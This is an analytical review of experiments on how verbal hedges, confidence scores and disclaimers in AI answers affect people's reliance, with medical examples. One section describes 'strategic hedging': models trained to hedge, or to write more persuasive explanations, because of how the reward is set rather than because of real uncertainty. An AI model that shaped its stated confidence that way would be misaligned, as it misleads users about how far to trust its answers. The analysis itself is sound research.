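# Hedged AI answers: their effect on human reliance and the incentives that phrasing rules create

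## Hedges, reliance and how reliance is measured

AI systems answer medical, legal and financial questions for a very large number of people. They can state an answer, such as a diagnosis, outright, or hedge it with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", a probability or a list of alternatives. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments to test whether hedging changes what people then do. The results matter to regulators because some rules are less strict for hedged outputs than for direct ones.

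Suppose a woman's calf is swollen and painful two days after a long flight, and she asks a chatbot what is wrong. She might get any of these answers:

- "You have a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. Go to hospital today."
- "I'm not sure, but this could be a deep vein thrombosis."
- "There is a 60% chance that this is a deep vein thrombosis."
- "In order of likelihood: deep vein thrombosis, a torn muscle, a burst cyst behind the knee, a skin infection."

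All four answers put the same diagnosis first, and she may well go to hospital after reading any of them. Nobody can tell from an answer's wording what effect it will have.

A blunt answer, or *directive output*, names one answer or action and presents it as the thing to accept or do. A *hedge* is wording that lowers the stated certainty of a particular claim, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "possibly". A *probability score* is a number for the chance that an answer is right or that an event will happen. A *differential list* gives several possible diagnoses, often ranked, instead of one. Real answers mix these forms. For example, a chatbot can hedge the diagnosis in one sentence and tell the user to go to hospital in the next.

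The same hedge can convey very different probabilities. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and language models express doubt, that people use and read "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. The interpretation also depends on the stakes. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when the condition is deafness than when it is insomnia, even if the two are equally common. Numbers are less vague, but speakers round them, and "60%" can suggest more precision than the speaker has.

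A *disclaimer* is a general warning that comes with an answer however certain the system is, such as "this is not medical advice". Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted only explicit statements that the model is not a licensed professional and that its response does not replace professional advice. They left out "consult your physician", which doesn't describe a limit of the model. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) classes that phrase as generic hedging and gives it two points out of five because it does not address the specific uncertainty. By the definition above, the phrase isn't a hedge, because the woman can read "please consult a doctor" and still think the clot is certain.

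Disclaimers depend partly on the case, and Sharma and colleagues found more of them on images of serious disease. But the differences between models are far too large for uncertainty to explain. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 35,055 mental health answers from 41 models, 11% of the answers carried a disclaimer that the model was not qualified. Twenty-one models used one in under 2% of their answers, and one model used it in 91%. These differences probably come mostly from how each developer built its model.

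### Watching what people do

*Reliance* means acting on an AI system's output. Researchers measure it through behaviour because reported trust is an unreliable guide. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, cite several studies in which reported trust and behaviour differed. They give the example of a radiographer who reads a scan with an AI aid, where the diagnosis leads to the treatment whatever the radiographer thinks of the aid. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also follow a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time.

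The usual experiment is the judge-advisor design, which Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in the 1990s to study advice between people. One participant, the judge, has to make a decision, and an advisor offers an opinion that the judge may use or ignore. In the newer experiments, the advisor is an AI system.

The design comes in two versions. In the two-step version, participants answer alone, then see the AI's answer, then may revise their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, 20 of which used this version. In the one-step version, participants see the AI's answer straight away and answer once, so the researchers need a separate group that works without the AI. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, chose the one-step version because they did not expect participants to be able to answer their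 medical questions alone.

The two-step version shows whether a given person changed their answer, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that people may cling to their first answer, and that many decisions outside the laboratory don't include an independent first answer. The woman with the swollen calf, for example, doesn't write down her own diagnosis before she opens the chatbot. The one-step version is closer to her situation, but it compares groups instead of individuals. For medicine, both versions share another weakness, since 20 of the 22 studies tested laypeople or online crowd workers.

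### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of final answers that match the AI's.

The *switching rate* is the share of cases in which a person switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases where their first answer differed from it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance itself almost the same way, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer given that their own was different. When the two answers match, reliance can't be observed. A doctor who suspected a clot before the chatbot mentioned one, and still suspects it afterwards, may have relied on the chatbot or ignored it.

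For numerical judgements researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is the shift towards the advice divided by the distance there was to cover:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a clot at 20%, the AI puts it at 60%, and the doctor revises to 30%. The doctor has moved 10 points across a 40-point gap, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if the doctor ignored the AI and 1 if the doctor adopted its figure. The weight is usually well below 0.5, though Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, found that people give more weight to an advisor who sounds competent.

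An average of this measure can hide differences in how people use advice. Love and colleagues describe a participant who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. The participant's mean is 0.3, although they never averaged the advice with their own estimate. Similarly, the mean might be the same whether a hedge slightly reduces everyone's reliance or makes a few people ignore the advice completely.

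### Influence, and how much of it survives a hedge

One-step experiments measure only how often people agree with the AI, which is a misleading measure of reliance because people sometimes reach the same answer unaided. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who never saw the AI still matched its yes-or-no answers about 58% of the time. Researchers therefore need to compare the agreement rate of people who saw the AI's answers with that of people who didn't.

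In a hypothetical example, three groups of a hundred people answer an easy question and a hard one. One group has no AI, one sees a direct answer from the AI, and one sees the same answer with a hedge.

| | Agree, no AI | Agree, direct answer | Agree, hedged answer | Influence, direct | Influence, hedged | Retained influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 70 | 80 | 75 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
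| Hard question | 20 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 75% |

The AI's direct answer changed the answers of about ten people on the easy question and about forty on the hard one. Measuring reliance by agreement gives the opposite ranking, because 80 people agreed with the AI on the easy question and 60 on the hard one. About 70 of those 80 would have given the same answer without the AI, compared with about 20 of the 60.

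*Influence* is this difference, the one an output makes to people's decisions compared with the decisions they would make without it. In an experiment of this kind it equals agreement with the AI minus agreement without it. *Retained influence* is the share of an unhedged answer's influence that remains when the answer is hedged:

retained influence = (agreement with hedged answer − agreement without AI) / (agreement with unhedged answer − agreement without AI)

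The ratio also changes which question the hedge appears to affect more. The hedge lowered agreement by ten points on the hard question and five on the easy one, but it removed a quarter of the influence on the hard question and half on the easy one.

Raees and Papangelis do not list retained influence among their metrics, but it can be calculated from any experiment with these three groups. It is unstable when the direct answer had little influence. If the true hedged figure on the easy question were 72 or 78 instead of 75, retained influence would be 20% or 80%. It can exceed 100% if a hedge makes people follow the AI more than a direct answer does, and it can fall below zero if the hedge drives them away from an answer they would have given unaided. It is also a net figure, so people whom the AI attracts and people whom it repels cancel out.

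Reliance is harder to measure when a chatbot lists several options. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what reliance means when a chatbot argues for two options and recommends neither. Researchers can partly address this by measuring influence, comparing how often people choose each option with and without the list. A list that leads people to choose its second option has influenced them, even though agreement with the first may fall. Long conversations are harder to measure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a chatbot can shape how someone frames a problem over many turns, leaving no single moment of advice to measure.

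### Which answers people stop following

A fall in reliance isn't necessarily an improvement, because a hedge can easily reduce *overreliance* (following the system when it is wrong) while increasing *underreliance* (rejecting it when it is right). Researchers therefore also split their results, including the accuracy of final answers, by whether the AI was right.

The split is clearest when the person's first answer is recorded. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases where that answer differs from the AI's into four outcomes. A person who was right can keep their answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who was wrong can accept the AI's correct answer or reject it. By contrast, under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, someone who answers wrongly alone, gets the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it counts as overreliant, even though the AI may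 have changed nothing.

Whether a hedge helps depends on *calibration*, the match between stated certainty and how often the system is right. In Ulmer and colleagues' standard example, answers with a confidence of 0.45 should be correct 45 times in 100. Verbal hedges can't be that exact, but hedged answers should at least be wrong more often than unhedged ones.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and people follow 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. They accept 72 correct answers and reject 2 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, so they score 74. If the developer hedges every answer and people follow only 70%, they reject 6 wrong answers instead of 2, but they also reject 16 more correct ones, and their score drops to 62. If the developer could hedge only the 20 wrong answers, and people followed half of those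 and still followed 90% of the rest, they would score 82, which is better than the AI's 80.

A developer who could identify every wrong answer would correct those answers instead of hedging them, so real hedges are only partly accurate. Their placement matters a good deal. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the wrong answers cut acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, while misplaced hedges cut acceptance of right answers from 87% to 49%.

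Guo and colleagues separate the two effects more formally. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's own answer and the AI's, and each time picks the one expected to give the better result. *Reliance loss* is how much worse this decision-maker would do if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does. *Discrimination loss* is the rest of the person's shortfall, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions. They express both as fractions of the largest possible gain from combining the person and the AI, compared with using the better of the two alone. A hedge on every answer can change how often people follow the AI, but it doesn't help them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

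### When the wording earns a reward

A hedge gives the reader information, but it can also benefit the company that builds the system. A *phrasing rule* is one that applies or not depending on the form or wording of an output. The clearest example is the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. An *effect rule* depends instead on how much the output influences the decision.

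If a phrasing rule is strict with directive outputs and lenient with lists and hedges, developers have a reason to train models to produce lists and hedges. Training pushes a model towards outputs that score well, and hedged outputs would score well whether or not the answer was in doubt. *Strategic hedging* is hedging whose frequency depends on the reward for appearing hedged instead of on the system's uncertainty. The term doesn't imply conscious intent. In principle, anyone with access to the training can test for strategic hedging by changing the reward, while holding the questions and the model's accuracy fixed, and checking whether the model hedges more or less often.

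On the hard question in the table, the hedged answer kept three quarters of its influence, so a phrasing rule that allowed the answer would also have allowed most of that influence. The effect of such a rule depends heavily on how much phrasing changes people's decisions in real experiments, and on whether a model rewarded for its phrasing would learn to soften its words while influencing decisions as much as before.

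## Verbal hedges and what people do after reading them

The most informative experiment on verbal hedges is still the one Kim and colleagues ran on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk in September 2023. It recorded what 404 people did with hedged and unhedged answers. Because it also included a group without AI, retained influence can be calculated from its results.

Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Few laypeople would know the answers, but participants were free to look them up. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing that July and chose the questions so that four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

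One group saw answers that all opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". For a second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right. Because the hedges replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", some of their effect may come from the absence of that word.

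| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges on half the answers | AI, impersonal hedges on half the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions, so they can differ from the raw percentages.

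### How much influence survived

Without hedges, the AI raised agreement by 22.5 points, from 58.4% to 80.9%. Kim and colleagues did not calculate retained influence, but it follows from their figures:

first-person group: (74.8 − 58.4) / (80.9 − 58.4) = 16.4 / 22.5 ≈ 73%

impersonal group: (77.6 − 58.4) / (80.9 − 58.4) = 19.2 / 22.5 ≈ 85%

The drop in agreement was statistically significant in the first-person group but not in the impersonal group. The data are therefore compatible with impersonal hedges having no effect on the group as a whole.

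Both percentages mix hedged and unhedged answers, so they understate the hedges' effect. On the hedged answers alone, agreement was 73.4% in the first-person group and 70.9% in the impersonal group. Against the same two baselines, retained influence was about 67% for first-person hedges and 56% for impersonal ones, which reverses their order in the mixed percentages.

Kim and colleagues concluded that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones, and comparisons between groups support this. Within groups, however, impersonal hedges had the larger effect. They lowered agreement by a statistically significant 13.8 points compared with the unhedged answers that the same people saw, while first-person hedges lowered it by 6.1 points, which was not significant.

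This may be because "I'm not sure" made people doubt the whole system, while "It's not clear" made them doubt only that answer. Some of the participants' comments fit this explanation. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to limitations of the system, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The first-person group was also less keen to use the system, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the group without hedges and 3.36 for the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group agreed with unhedged answers slightly more often than people who never saw a hedge (84.7% against 80.9%), perhaps because they took a missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

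The groups had about 90 people each and differed by only a few points, so the experiment doesn't settle which wording is stronger. It does suggest that a hedged answer kept more than half of its influence with either wording.

That influence is also measured against an unusual baseline, because 93% of people in the group without AI said they had based their answer on their own internet search, compared with 19% of those who saw the AI's unhedged answers. The 22.5 points are therefore the difference between having the AI's answer and, for most people, doing a web search. The AI's influence might have looked quite different if the group without AI had been guessing.

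### Whether reliance falls more on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, which split the results by whether the AI was right. On yes-or-no questions, anyone who answers correctly when the AI is wrong has disagreed with it, so the table shows the AI's influence both when it was right and when it was wrong.

When the AI was wrong, its influence was 31.7 points without hedges, 24.6 points in the impersonal group and 16.9 points in the first-person group. First-person hedges on half of the answers cut the AI's influence towards mistakes by nearly half. When the AI was right, hedges did not reduce its influence, which was between 10 and 13 points in all three groups. People with hedged answers still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

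The hedges were placed at random, yet they worked selectively, most likely because they led people to look for other evidence. When an answer carried a first-person hedge, the share of participants who said they had based their final answer on the AI fell from 73% to 57%, and the share who had searched the internet rose from 23% to 34%. With impersonal hedges, people spent about 2.2 minutes on a question instead of 1.8. "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google," one participant wrote. Searching often helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, so a hedge can improve decisions even if it is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

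The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they searched, and within each group people were hardly more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones (75.7% versus 73.6% in the group that saw first-person hedges).

A pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found a similar pattern. Participants answered trivia questions with a chatbot and could click a button to see its source. They did so for 30% of the plain answers and 70% of those that began with "I'm not sure". Yet the share of answers they adopted was only 7 percentage points lower for hedged answers when the source supported the answer, and 10 points lower when the source was irrelevant. The study had only six participants, so its results are very weak evidence, though they justify a larger study.

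The effect of hedging also depends on how often the AI is right. Kim and colleagues' system was right half the time, which made hedging look more helpful than it would with a more accurate AI. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong. If an AI was right on 90 questions out of 100 and hedged every answer this way, and people reacted as they did in the experiment, the hedges would cause ten or eleven wrong decisions and prevent one or two. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by only three or four points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong, but on the same assumption they would still do net harm once the AI was right more than roughly 70% of the time.

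### When people cannot check

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested people who had little information besides the AI's answer. They recruited 301 US residents through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and 179 took part in the experiments on hedging. Each of the 179 judged 40 answers from one of three language models, either to four-option exam questions or to trivia questions. The answers expressed three levels of certainty: "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure".

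Participants first estimated the probability that the AI was right. Each step down in the certainty of the AI's phrasing lowered their estimates for all three models, and the statistical evidence for this was very strong.

On the exam questions, participants then chose an answer using what they knew and what the AI had told them. Across all the experiments with these questions, including those without deliberate hedging, they picked the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

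The researchers also simulated an AI whose phrasing matched its internal confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to its answer. Participants had seen the phrases in all combinations, so the researchers could keep only the cases in which the two matched. In those cases, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the models' ordinary explanations. Their choices were no more accurate, however, because they could tell which answers were doubtful but had nothing better to replace them with.

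The question format also helps explain why the result differs from Kim and colleagues', since a person who rejects one wrong option out of four still has three to choose from. The 82% can't be converted into a measure of retained influence, because it pools all the levels of certainty and the study had no group without AI.

### Hedges in the right places

When people can't check an AI's answers, a hedge can help only if it appears on the wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (September 2026) tested how much this placement matters.

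The task was a puzzle in which a person who can see a target pattern describes a piece to an AI. The AI then picks one of 24 similar-looking pieces, which the person can't see. The 210 participants, UK adults recruited through Prolific, only read recordings of earlier games up to one of the AI's moves. They then said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Their choices had no effect on the game, so the study measured stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than the behaviour Kim and colleagues recorded.

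The AI was right on only 36% of the moves. Its original messages often just repeated the person's vague description, and participants who saw those messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves and 79% of its right ones, so they could not tell the two apart. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece the AI had picked, participants accepted 57% of the wrong moves and still accepted 79% of the right ones.

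For another group, the researchers kept the descriptions and added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of wrong moves fell from 59% to 34%, a statistically significant drop. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. Participants who saw the hedges did about as well as a group that could see the board.

The researchers had placed those hedges using the correct answers. To see what a real system could manage, they asked the AI in a separate query to spread its belief over the 24 pieces, and hedged the move whenever the belief was widely spread. The results were much worse:

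| | Precise description only | Same moves with the AI's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong moves that the AI hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Accepted right moves that the AI hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Accepted wrong moves that the AI failed to hedge | 56% | 62% |

The fall on wrong moves was not statistically significant. The larger fall on right moves was based on only 13 moves, and the researchers did not test it separately. There may well be a real effect on wrong moves that the study, with about 42 people in each group, was too small to confirm. But the results give no sign that people took a hedge more seriously when the move was wrong than when it was right.

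The AI's hedges did a poor job of separating wrong moves from right ones. Of its 42 hedges, 29 (69%) fell on wrong moves, but 64% of all the moves were wrong. Newer models did somewhat better on a larger set of moves, though not by enough. The researchers replayed the games to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and found that hedging the more uncertain half of each model's moves would flag 57% to 68% of the wrong moves and 41% to 48% of the right ones.

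Even the perfectly placed hedges changed how confident the AI sounded far more than they changed what people believed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the hedged moves sounded 50 points less confident, but people's estimate that the AI had picked the right piece fell by only 17 points, from 63 to 46. Participants still accepted those moves in a third of their decisions.

### What comes after the hedge

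A hedge is usually a few words at the start of a longer answer, and the rest of the answer can weaken its effect. Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length and the certainty of explanations. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a phrase expressing the level of certainty, in about nine words. Short explanations had 24 to 34 words and long ones had 64 to 115, depending on the model.

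People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in those with long explanations. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant rated a right answer above a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The data favoured no real difference between the long explanations and the bare answers.

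One of the long, unsure explanations shows how this can happen. The question was about two carts that collide and stick together. The model began by writing that it was "not completely sure" of its answer and repeated the hedge halfway through, but it ended by stating that same answer, that the carts would have the same velocity. A reader who gets to the end therefore sees the argument for the answer after the hedge.

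Counting hedges is a poor way to estimate an answer's influence, because a longer explanation can raise readers' confidence without claiming more certainty. A developer who had to add "I am not sure" could win back some of the lost confidence by letting the model explain itself at greater length. This could also happen unintentionally. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences may already push models towards overly convincing explanations, since people tend to prefer longer ones.

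By contrast, the extra words in the puzzle study helped, as length does when it gives people something they can test. Even without a hedge, the precise descriptions cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points because participants could compare them with what the person had asked for.

### Small, absent and reversed effects

Other recent experiments make the effect of stated confidence look smaller, and sometimes put it in the opposite direction.

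*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared four ways for a chatbot to show high or low confidence in answers about gardening, maths and medicine: a percentage, a label, a graphic, and confidence wording combined with sources. Participants rated the high-confidence answers as more accurate, but only slightly (3.77 versus 3.62, about a sixth of a standard deviation). On another rating, the level of confidence made no detectable difference. These results are ratings pooled across all four formats, so they don't show what the wording did by itself or how it affected behaviour.

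*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied how finely an AI marked its uncertainty, from the whole output down to individual tokens (words or pieces of words). Token-level marks led to significantly higher agreement with the AI. Participants' reported confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between any of the conditions, including the one with no marks. The marks were not verbal hedges, but the result suggests that displaying doubt does not always lower reliance. It is also another case in which people's reports did not match their behaviour.

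*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants read statements along with an AI's verdict on whether each was truthful or deceptive. The verdicts came at five levels of confidence, from "indecisive" to "very confident", and the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time. People wrongly rejected confident accusations of lying, which suggests that stated confidence doesn't always make people more likely to follow an AI's answer. They may be reluctant to call someone a liar on an AI's judgment, and might similarly resist medical answers with serious consequences.

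Moderate hedging might even be an advantage for an AI. In 2025 Xu, Song and Lee reported an experiment in which 156 people played Codenames, a game of working out which words a clue refers to, with simulated help from a language model. The model's advice expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with medium uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate. Clues in Codenames are ambiguous by design, so moderately cautious advice may have seemed appropriate to the players. Xu and colleagues measured how well people played and how they felt about the help, which isn't the same as how often they followed it. Still, their result means that more hedging doesn't always reduce trust.

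### The people who took part

None of these experiments tested doctors, or patients making decisions about their own health. Most participants were online workers in the United States or the United Kingdom. Kim and colleagues paid theirs $5 for about 20 minutes, and discarded 252 of 656 completed responses under quality checks set in advance. Wrong answers had no consequences for the remaining participants. The researchers note that people may act differently when the symptoms are their own, and when they use a system repeatedly instead of in a single session.

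The experiment took place in September 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for ten months, and "I'm not sure, but" from a machine may have been more striking than it is now. More than half of the 186 participants who saw hedges took them to mean that the system had been unable to answer the question properly. A handful gave other explanations, such as that the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. If companies began hedging to satisfy a rule and users found out, the cynical reading could become the usual one, and hedges would then warn people less than they did in this experiment. Kim and colleagues advised regulators against blanket requirements on expressing uncertainty until there was more research.

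The tasks also made checking unusually easy. Kim and colleagues' participants could check a hedged answer with a web search in a minute or two, which probably explains much of the benefit. The woman with the swollen calf can't find out from a web search whether she has a clot. She needs an ultrasound scan in hospital, and the blunt answer would have been to go there anyway, so a hedge that made her check would leave her decision much the same.

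## Probability scores and stated confidence

A probability score looks more precise than "I'm not sure", but it can be just as easy to misunderstand because the same percentage can measure different things. Even readers who understand the score may act just as they would have after an unhedged answer.

### What the number measures

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the swollen calf, "Deep vein thrombosis: 60%." She can read the number as the chance that the diagnosis is right or the chance that she has a clot, since the two are the same. But if the chatbot tells her, "No clot: 10%," the number could mean a 10% chance that she has a clot, which is fairly reassuring, or a 10% chance that the answer is right, in which case she very probably has one.

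Clinicians can face the same ambiguity. In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues showed clinicians electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with a percentage labelled "Computer certainty index for a STEMI". A STEMI is a severe heart attack that needs urgent treatment. The researchers described the number as the computer's certainty in its own diagnosis. But they counted a low number on a normal ECG as correct, which makes sense only if the number is the chance of a STEMI.

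A single percentage also can't show how uncertain the estimate is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the uncertainty of the prediction. For example, a model might put a risk at 60% whether its estimates range from 58% to 62% or from 30% to 90%.

The face recognition software in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) rates the similarity of two photographs and classifies them as the same person only if the rating is at least 60%. Similarity ratings aren't probabilities. The software classifies a pair rated 55% as a mismatch, although someone who read the rating as the chance of a match would lean slightly towards a match. The lower the rating, the clearer the mismatch, so "mismatch, 25%" can look doubtful when it is a stronger verdict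 than "mismatch, 55%".

Language models add a further problem because they can produce a confidence score simply by writing one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models to rate how likely their answer was to be correct, from 0 to 100. It found that a model's reported confidence depended more on how committed it was to its answer than on whether the answer was right.

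### When a score changes the decision

To act on a score, a reader has to compare it, at least roughly, with a threshold above which they follow the AI.

Suppose the woman thinks that missing a clot would be nine times as bad as a needless trip to hospital. If *p* is the chance of a clot, she should go when

9 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means whenever *p* is above 10%. A score of 95% sends her to hospital, and so does a score of 51%. The developer could lower the score from one to the other, and the answer would sound far less certain but keep all of its influence on her.

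AI confidence scores of 51% and 95% can lead to different decisions. Suppose a doctor reads an ECG as normal and is 70% confident in that reading, but an AI disagrees. The doctor should keep the original reading if the AI's score is 51% and switch if it is 95%. This assumes that the score is well calibrated and that the doctor has no other reason to prefer either answer.

The difference in influence between a 51% score and a 95% score depends on how many people have a threshold for acting between the two. Among a hundred people who would not act without the AI, sixty might have thresholds below 51%, thirty might have thresholds between 51% and 95%, and ten might not act even at 95%. The higher score would lead ninety people to act and the lower one sixty, so the lower score would have two thirds of the higher score's influence.

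Real decisions fit this account only loosely. In two studies that Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians who were less confident in their own answer were more likely to switch to the AI's, as the account predicts. But people often set the threshold badly. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own. When they were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time and saw its answers, they still got only 49.8% right. They would probably have done much better by accepting every AI answer.

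Showing the score can also move the threshold. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence shifted towards the AI's stated confidence, which made some overconfident people more overconfident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. A doctor who makes the same mistake as the AI may therefore become surer of it after seeing a high score.

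### The evidence from clinicians

Very few studies have examined how clinicians respond to scores. Jackson and colleagues searched three databases for studies published between June 2013 and May 2025 that tested what makes AI advice more or less effective in medicine. They screened 5,850 articles and included 45, each with at least 30 health professionals. Only two tested the effect of conveying the AI's certainty.

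In spring 2019, Knoery and colleagues recruited 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff for an online survey. Participants judged whether each of 36 ECGs showed a STEMI. Twelve did, 12 were normal and 12 were borderline. Most of the ECGs carried an invented certainty index.

| Certainty index | Number of readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 815 | 81% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 906 | 75% |
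| High (80–100%) | 814 | 65% |

The percentages in the table follow from the study's counts and odds ratios. Compared with no index, a high index roughly halved the odds of a correct reading (odds ratio 0.49), a statistically significant difference. Low and medium indices made no statistically significant difference.

Knoery and colleagues report as their main result that showing clinicians an index improved accuracy, and Jackson and colleagues repeat this. But by the study's own counts, clinicians were right on 1,868 of 2,535 readings with an index (73.7%) and on 574 of 727 without one (79.0%). The table agrees with these counts, so the reported improvement is almost certainly a mistake.

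The drop at high certainty is harder to interpret. Jackson and colleagues suggest automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. This is plausible because two thirds of the ECGs didn't show a STEMI, and a high index on any of those pointed to the wrong answer. But if clinicians were following the index, they should have done better when it was correct than when it was incorrect, and Knoery and colleagues found no significant difference. That comparison left out the borderline ECGs, where a misleading index may have had the most effect.

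The ECGs might also explain the drop. The number of readings in each row is almost exactly a multiple of 91, which suggests that each ECG always appeared with an index from the same category. If so, everyone saw the high indices on the same nine ECGs, and those nine may have been harder to read.

The other study that Jackson and colleagues found involved 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. Every piece of advice came with a random confidence score between 65% and 94%. The physicians diagnosed correctly about 89% of the time when the AI was right and 25% when it was wrong. The score had no detectable effect on how confident they were in their diagnoses or how useful they found the advice.

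The score seemed to affect which explanations helped. When the advice was right, marking the relevant area of the X-ray worked better than showing a typical example of the disease, but only at low scores for radiologists and only at high scores for other physicians. The researchers also made the marks more precise at high scores, so the score itself may not have caused this difference. Because everyone saw a score, the study can't show whether having one is better than having none.

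### Similarity ratings and face matching

In their third experiment, Kokje and colleagues compared AI advice with and without a number. Seventy-five people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI labelled each of the 160 pairs a "match" or "mismatch" and was right on 148. On half of the pairs, participants also saw the similarity rating behind the label.

The ratings raised people's accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. The improvement came entirely from pairs the AI got right. When the AI was wrong, people did slightly worse with the ratings, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). Kokje and colleagues attribute the overall gain to people relying more on the AI when they had the ratings. When an AI is right more than 90% of the time, almost anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their average score.

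The researchers had hoped the ratings might protect people from the AI's mistakes. But the rating and the verdict come from the same comparison of two faces, so if the software misjudges how alike they are, both will be wrong. A rating can warn people about borderline cases near 60%, but not about a mistake the software makes with a rating of 20% or 90%.

An earlier experiment in the same series tested a different number, the system's overall accuracy. Ninety-four participants saw verdicts from what they thought were three algorithms, one described as 95% accurate, one as 70% accurate and one with no stated accuracy. All the verdicts came from the same software. Participants' own accuracy did not differ significantly between the three, even though a system that is wrong on 30% of pairs needs far more checking than one that is wrong on 5%.

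### Scores that are too high or too low

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that people followed an AI more when its confidence score was high, but made no better decisions overall. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* explains that people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence, so they had little to contribute when they overrode it. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that adding explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations but did not improve their performance beyond what confidence scores alone achieved.

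In *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing the AI's confidence helped participants agree with it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong.

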